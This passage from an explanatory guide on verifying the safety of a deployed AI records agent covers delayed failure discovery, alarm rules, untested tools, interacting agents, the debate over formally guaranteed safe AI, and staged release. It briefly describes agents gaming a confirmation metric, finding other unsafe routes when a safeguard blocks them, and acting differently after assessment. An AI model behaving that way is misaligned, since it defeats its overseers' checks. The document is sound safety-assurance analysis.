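Anyone counting such incidents in July would have recorded none for June. The June count may still be incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a parliamentary hearing in October that it was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025. Faster detection seems possible. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that after OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring, it told the state of New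 South Wales about another incident within 48 hours.

Delays like these make a failure rate look too low. Suppose the records agent fails at the feared rate, and customers take two months on average to notice a missing record, with exponentially distributed delays. Ten deletions happen in the first month, but by the end of it customers will have noticed only about two on average. The company would then estimate a rate of two in a million sessions, and the likelihood ratio would be about 1/80, which looks like strong evidence for the tolerated rate.

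To correct this, the company can count each session only in proportion to the chance that a deletion in it would have come to light by now. If G(u) is the share of deletions that someone discovers within time u, the estimated rate is

discovered deletions / Σ G(age of session).

In this example, the million sessions count as about 213,000, so two discoveries give a rate of about nine in a million, close to the true rate of ten. The likelihood ratio needs the same adjustment. A session with no discovered deletion should reduce the ratio very little at first, and by the full 9 millionths only once a deletion would almost certainly have been discovered.

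The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of G. Early in a deployment, the company has seen only the deletions that were found quickly, so it will underestimate the usual delay. Deletions that nobody ever discovers don't appear in the data. A new search of old logs also speeds up discovery, so the company should record both when each deletion happened and when someone found it. Otherwise, a thorough review in August would look like a rise in deletions that month.

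Until a company learns which outcomes were failures, it can watch indirect signs, such as changes in the kinds of request or in the monitor's scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, withholding for 30 to 180 days which ones were fraudulent. The indirect signs revealed every artificial change in the kinds of transaction, but none of the changes in which the transactions looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. The paper also scored the quality of the available evidence from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the minimum acceptable score. After 60 days without new outcomes, the score was 0.418 even when nothing had changed, though the score depends on weights and limits chosen for the test.

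The records agent could have the same blind spot. If an updated model starts to interpret "the old one" as an account more often than as a phone number, deletions could increase while the customers, their requests and the number of tool calls all stay the same.

### What to decide before release

A company that chooses its alarm rule after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that produces the result it wants. Sokolova and Sokolov advise setting the hypothesis, the population and the error limit in advance, and recording what information people had at each check.

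The company must first choose a reference rate. If it uses the tolerated rate, an alarm means that the agent has probably crossed the limit. But if the agent's rate before release was one in 10 million, that rate could increase fivefold without crossing the limit. To detect such an increase, the company needs another test that uses the lower rate as its reference. That test would be slow, because even at five times its earlier rate, the agent deletes a record only once every two months.

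The alarm level, like the threshold for single sessions, should depend on what the company will do when the alarm goes off. A level of 10 means responding to every deletion, which is reasonable if an engineer only has to investigate that session. Taking the agent out of service might require a level of 100 or 1,000. The company should not publish the rate measured when the alarm goes off as the agent's failure rate, because alarms follow an unusually high number of failures and that rate is usually an overestimate.

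One named person should have the authority to act on an alarm, and a substitute should cover nights and holidays. The company also needs a contact at each outside organisation that the agent could harm. OpenAI's strategy chief told the Australian hearing that his company had learned to report incidents even when it has only partial information.

Finally, the company has to decide whether to reset the test when it updates the model. If the hypothesis is that every session, under any version, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion, the test can continue. Clean sessions from old versions would then make the company slower to notice that a new version is worse. If the company restarts an ordinary likelihood ratio after every monthly update, each restart adds a 1% chance of a false alarm, or up to 12% a year. Raising the alarm level from 100 to 1,200 would bring the yearly maximum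 back to 1%.

Restarting also discards evidence of danger. Suppose the evidence stands at 60 when an update is due. Resetting it to 1 would mean assuming that the update has fixed the problem before anyone has shown that it has. A CUSUM suits updates better because it keeps this evidence but does not let past good behaviour offset later failures. The new version would need about 455,000 clean sessions to bring the evidence from 60 down to 1. The company can run a separate test on the new version alone, starting from 1. It must also recheck how often attempts lead to deletions, because the new model may make fewer attempts that the database blocks and more that it allows.

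## What cannot be guaranteed in open-ended settings

The tests, rules and alarms described so far depend on four assumptions: that someone has listed the harmful event; that the agent, its tools and the systems around it haven't changed since the test; that real sessions fall within the range of situations the test covered; and that the logs show what happened. Grounding errors and late discoveries can make the last assumption false. All four may hold for years for a factory robot behind a fence, but they probably won't hold for long for an agent whose customers can ask for anything in their own words.

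### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose the records agent passes a test of 3 million sessions without a wrongful deletion. But in 20 sessions per million, it sends one customer's bill to another customer with the same name. The test contained about 60 of these mistakes, and the grader reported none because it checked only for deletions. The company's claim about deletions is still correct, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe.

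The company should keep its test trajectories so that it can grade them again when someone thinks of a new harm. It can also have people read a random sample without a list of failures to look for. If they read 3,000 sessions and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 sessions for the combined rate of all the harms they would have recognised. That limit is weak, and it doesn't cover harms that look normal to the readers.

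Another approach is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses such conservative conditions, which are meant to be enough to ensure safety even if they also forbid some safe behaviour. For example, the agent might be allowed to change only the fields that a customer names, and to send documents only to the address on her account. These limits would have stopped the misdirected bills even if nobody had predicted them. They would also stop the agent from correcting an obvious error in a postcode, or from sending a bill to a customer's accountant at her request.

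A definition of harm can also stop capturing the harm it was written for once engineers use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If they train the agent to avoid unconfirmed deletions, it may learn to get confirmations more easily, for instance by asking at the end of a long message. Unconfirmed deletions would then fall to zero while customers lost as many records as before.

### Tools and uses added after testing

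Suppose the company adds a tool for transferring account history, and 2% of sessions use it. The earlier test contained no such sessions. If the agent wrongly deleted a record in one in 20,000 of them, those deletions alone would reach the tolerated failure rate. Ruling this out takes about 60,000 sessions with the new tool without a wrongful deletion.

That is feasible, but the tool may also affect the other 98% of sessions. The agent typically reads a description of every available tool before it starts, so adding a tool can change how it handles the same request. Tools can also be dangerous in combination. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and one more tool adds another 20.

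The agent's uses can change even if the company changes nothing. Customers may discover that it can handle the accounts of relatives who have died, even though nobody has tested whether it can identify who may consent to deleting them. More generally, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) argues that a finite assessment cannot bound later behaviour if the system may act differently after the assessment.

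### Customers who adapt to the agent

Suppose the agent announces each change and goes ahead unless the customer objects. In ten of every million sessions, it chooses the wrong record to delete and announces the deletion. During testing, customers catch nine of these ten mistakes, so the agent deletes one wrong record per million sessions. After a year without trouble, they read less carefully and catch only five, so the rate rises to five per million. If they stop reading altogether, it rises to ten per million.

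In this example, customers became careless because the agent was reliable, so the reliability that produced a good test result also helped make that result out of date. The company could track how often customers object, but fewer objections might mean either that the agent is making fewer mistakes or that customers have stopped reading.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from driving. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help from its test driver, it probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. That conclusion might no longer hold if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Since powerful AI is likely to create new situations wherever people use it, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will change.

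### Several agents on the same accounts

Suppose the company also has a billing agent, which removes accounts with no balance and no recent activity. A customer asks the records agent to move her balance to a new account, and it does. That night, the billing agent finds the old account empty and deletes it, along with its history and backups. Neither agent has broken its own rules. Testing either agent alone for 3 million sessions would have shown no deletions of this kind, so the company can't calculate the combined failure rate from the agents' separate failure rates.

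The company could test the agents together, but five agents sharing accounts form ten pairs, and the order of their actions also matters. It is simpler to put the confirmation rule in the database, where it applies to every agent, and to lock an account while one agent works on it. The billing agent would then have to ask customers before removing old accounts, and agents would sometimes have to wait for one another.

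Customers may also use their own AI assistants to deal with the company, so a click on a confirmation link does not show that the customer herself agreed.

### What a full proof would require

Since a proof also covers untested cases, it might seem to solve these problems. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components of such a proof:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
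- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

Without a world model, engineers can prove only how outputs depend on inputs. That is enough to verify the confirmation rule in the database gateway. To prove that no customer loses a record she wanted to keep, they would also have to model the purge job, the billing agent, the backups and what the customer means by "the old one".

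Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours instead and proving the system safe for all of them. This works for the gateway, which blocks an unconfirmed deletion whatever the customer writes. But if the set includes customers who click the link by mistake, no agent that can delete records can be proved safe. If it leaves them out, the proof may succeed, but it won't apply to some of the company's real customers.

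Harm is also hard to define mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

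Language models can help people write specifications, but they often change the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas and Nowroozi, 2026) reviews work published since 2022 and finds no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans across a whole task. When models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

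Alfonseca and colleagues argue more generally, using computability theory (the study of what programs can calculate), that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never takes an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, objects to press summaries that took this to rule out safe design. Even if no single method can check every program, engineers can prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed to be checked. For the records agent, the main obstacle is the practical one of writing an adequate model and specification.

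### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that AI systems in safety-critical roles need quantitative guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide strong enough ones. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The paper offers bridge building as a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

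A formal guarantee would also make the developer's assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public could challenge them. Developers could reuse much of the work for later systems, which would lower the cost of making those systems safe. The guarantee can be a proof of perfect safety, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees require at least level 8. Standard test suites are at level 2. Importance sampling would probably be near level 6, because it is certain to find every kind of failure only if it runs forever.

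Critics argue that the guarantees would apply only to a model of the world. Andrew Dickson makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which Nora Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally verified its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely or that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

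In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even small language models are far too large for existing verification tools. Ammann replies that the approach verifies a system's outputs against a world model, which doesn't require proving anything about the whole network. But Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only replaces this problem with another, because the developer then has to show that the model matches reality.

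A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues helps to show how large the moved problem is. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe in the model will be safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The records agent makes 50 calls per session, so limiting it to one failure per million sessions requires an ε of about 2 in 100 million, the same as the tolerated hazard per call. Establishing this by observation alone would take about 150 million calls without a relevant error in the model. That is 3 million sessions, as many as testing the agent directly would take. The proof therefore reduces testing only if the company has other reasons to trust the model, as it might for a database whose code engineers can inspect.

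Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it might correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's post, adds that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include probabilities of harm.

The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis machines. Dickson argues that nobody could prove them safe, because predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a human body. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is too difficult at present. But it shows how a conservative model can avoid a complete simulation by giving up some usefulness.

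Ammann also concedes that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and to problems that depend on what individual people do. It is better suited to systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects in the comments that advocates cite well-understood systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. He wants to see a demonstration. He also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when that model no longer fits the world.

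The British research agency ARIA has since changed its plans for a programme based on these ideas. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it stopped funding the development of specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, suggested a formally verified firewall as the programme's first demonstration. In May 2026, Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof and made cybersecurity the initial focus. The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

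The new plan also predicts that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine. The critics had identified the same weakness. Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, so its usefulness is not really in dispute. For the records agent, both sides could support proving properties of the gateway and the purge job, but neither offers a way to prove that the agent will always understand its customers.

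### A declared operating range

If a company can't guarantee safety everywhere, it can limit where the agent operates. An *operating range* lists the conditions in which the evidence that a system is safe applies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the car is still within its range and a simpler backup system that takes over when it isn't.

For the records agent, the range might include address changes, look-ups and ordinary billing requests, with a fixed set of tools and at most 50 calls per session. Staff would handle everything else. Suppose 4% of sessions are outside this range, and the agent wrongly deletes a record in 200 per million of them and in 0.5 per million of the rest. Without a restriction, it would wrongly delete about 8.5 records a month. If a program recognises 95% of the sessions outside the range and sends them to staff,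 the agent would wrongly delete about 0.9 records a month, just within the tolerated rate. If the program recognises only 80%, the agent would wrongly delete about 2.1.

At ten minutes each, 38,000 sessions a month take about 6,300 hours of staff time, or the work of 37 full-time employees. The customers in these sessions also have to wait, and they may be the ones who most needed an agent that could handle unusual requests.

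A range also covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. If an engineer shortens the purge job's delay from two weeks to one day, every request may still pass the range check.

### Removing or delaying irreversible actions

The company could take away the agent's ability to delete records and let it only mark them for deletion. The database would hide a marked record at once but keep it for a fixed period before erasing it. Engineers could prove, without modelling the language model or the customer, that the database keeps every marked record for the full period.

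The protection then depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. Suppose the agent wrongly marks ten records a month for deletion, and customers take two months on average to notice, with exponentially distributed delays as before. Keeping the records for 30 days would save about four of the ten. To save nine, the company would need to keep them for about four and a half months. A reminder email before the final deletion might save as many with a shorter retention period, if customers read it.

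Customers who really want their data erased would have to wait just as long, and privacy law may not allow that. The company would also be holding more personal data that could be stolen. A delay would not prevent harms that happen immediately, such as showing one customer another's bill. To prevent those, the company would have to review messages before they are sent, which would remove much of the benefit of an agent that answers at once.

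Blocking an action may also lead the agent to try something else. Dantas and Nowroozi cite a study using τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. However, Agent-C enforced its rules on the same benchmark without reducing the number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. For the records agent, the other route could again be closing accounts.

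### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by releasing each new version to a few customers first. If the records agent fails at the feared rate, a first stage of 10,000 sessions will cause an average of 0.1 deletions. Because so few deletions are expected, the stage also provides little information about whether the agent has the fault. The table treats each stage size separately.

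| Sessions in the stage | Average deletions at the feared rate | Chance of a clean stage at the feared rate | Upper limit after a clean stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 300 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 30 in a million |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 10 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000 | 30 | Almost zero | 1 in a million |

If the first stage has no failures, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the feared rate. An agent at the tolerated rate would pass this stage 99% of the time and an agent at the feared rate 90% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence of which agent the company has. Counting unconfirmed attempts too would provide more evidence. A larger stage would also provide more evidence, but it would put more customers at risk. An alarm on the failure rate would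 limit that risk, usually stopping the stage after about four deletions.

Small stages are much better at catching common faults. If an update makes the agent delete a record in one session in 1,000, a stage of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly reveal it. If the same update were released to everyone, about 33 customers would lose records on the first day.

A stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear. If the company sent all its traffic to the new version, it would finish 10,000 sessions in about seven hours, but the purge job in session B wouldn't delete the record for another two weeks. If it sent 1% of its traffic, the stage would take a month. Even then, some customers wouldn't yet have noticed a missing record, and few would have used the new version long enough to become careless. The company should choose the sessions at random, because volunteers may be more patient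 or more technically skilled than other customers.

Frequent updates also make the failure rate harder to verify. If the company replaces the agent every month, each version handles only a million sessions, and a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. No version would run long enough to show from real use alone that it meets the tolerated rate. The company could run the full test in simulation before each update, but the result would depend on the simulation's accuracy. It could instead update the agent every three months, but customers would wait longer for improvements and fixes for known faults.

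Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a fixed period. If developers hadn't verified the system again by the end of that period, it would shut down or switch to a safe mode. For the records agent, the safe mode could be the fixed menu described earlier, with staff handling everything the menu can't. The company would have to keep enough trained staff for this, even in months when it didn't need them.
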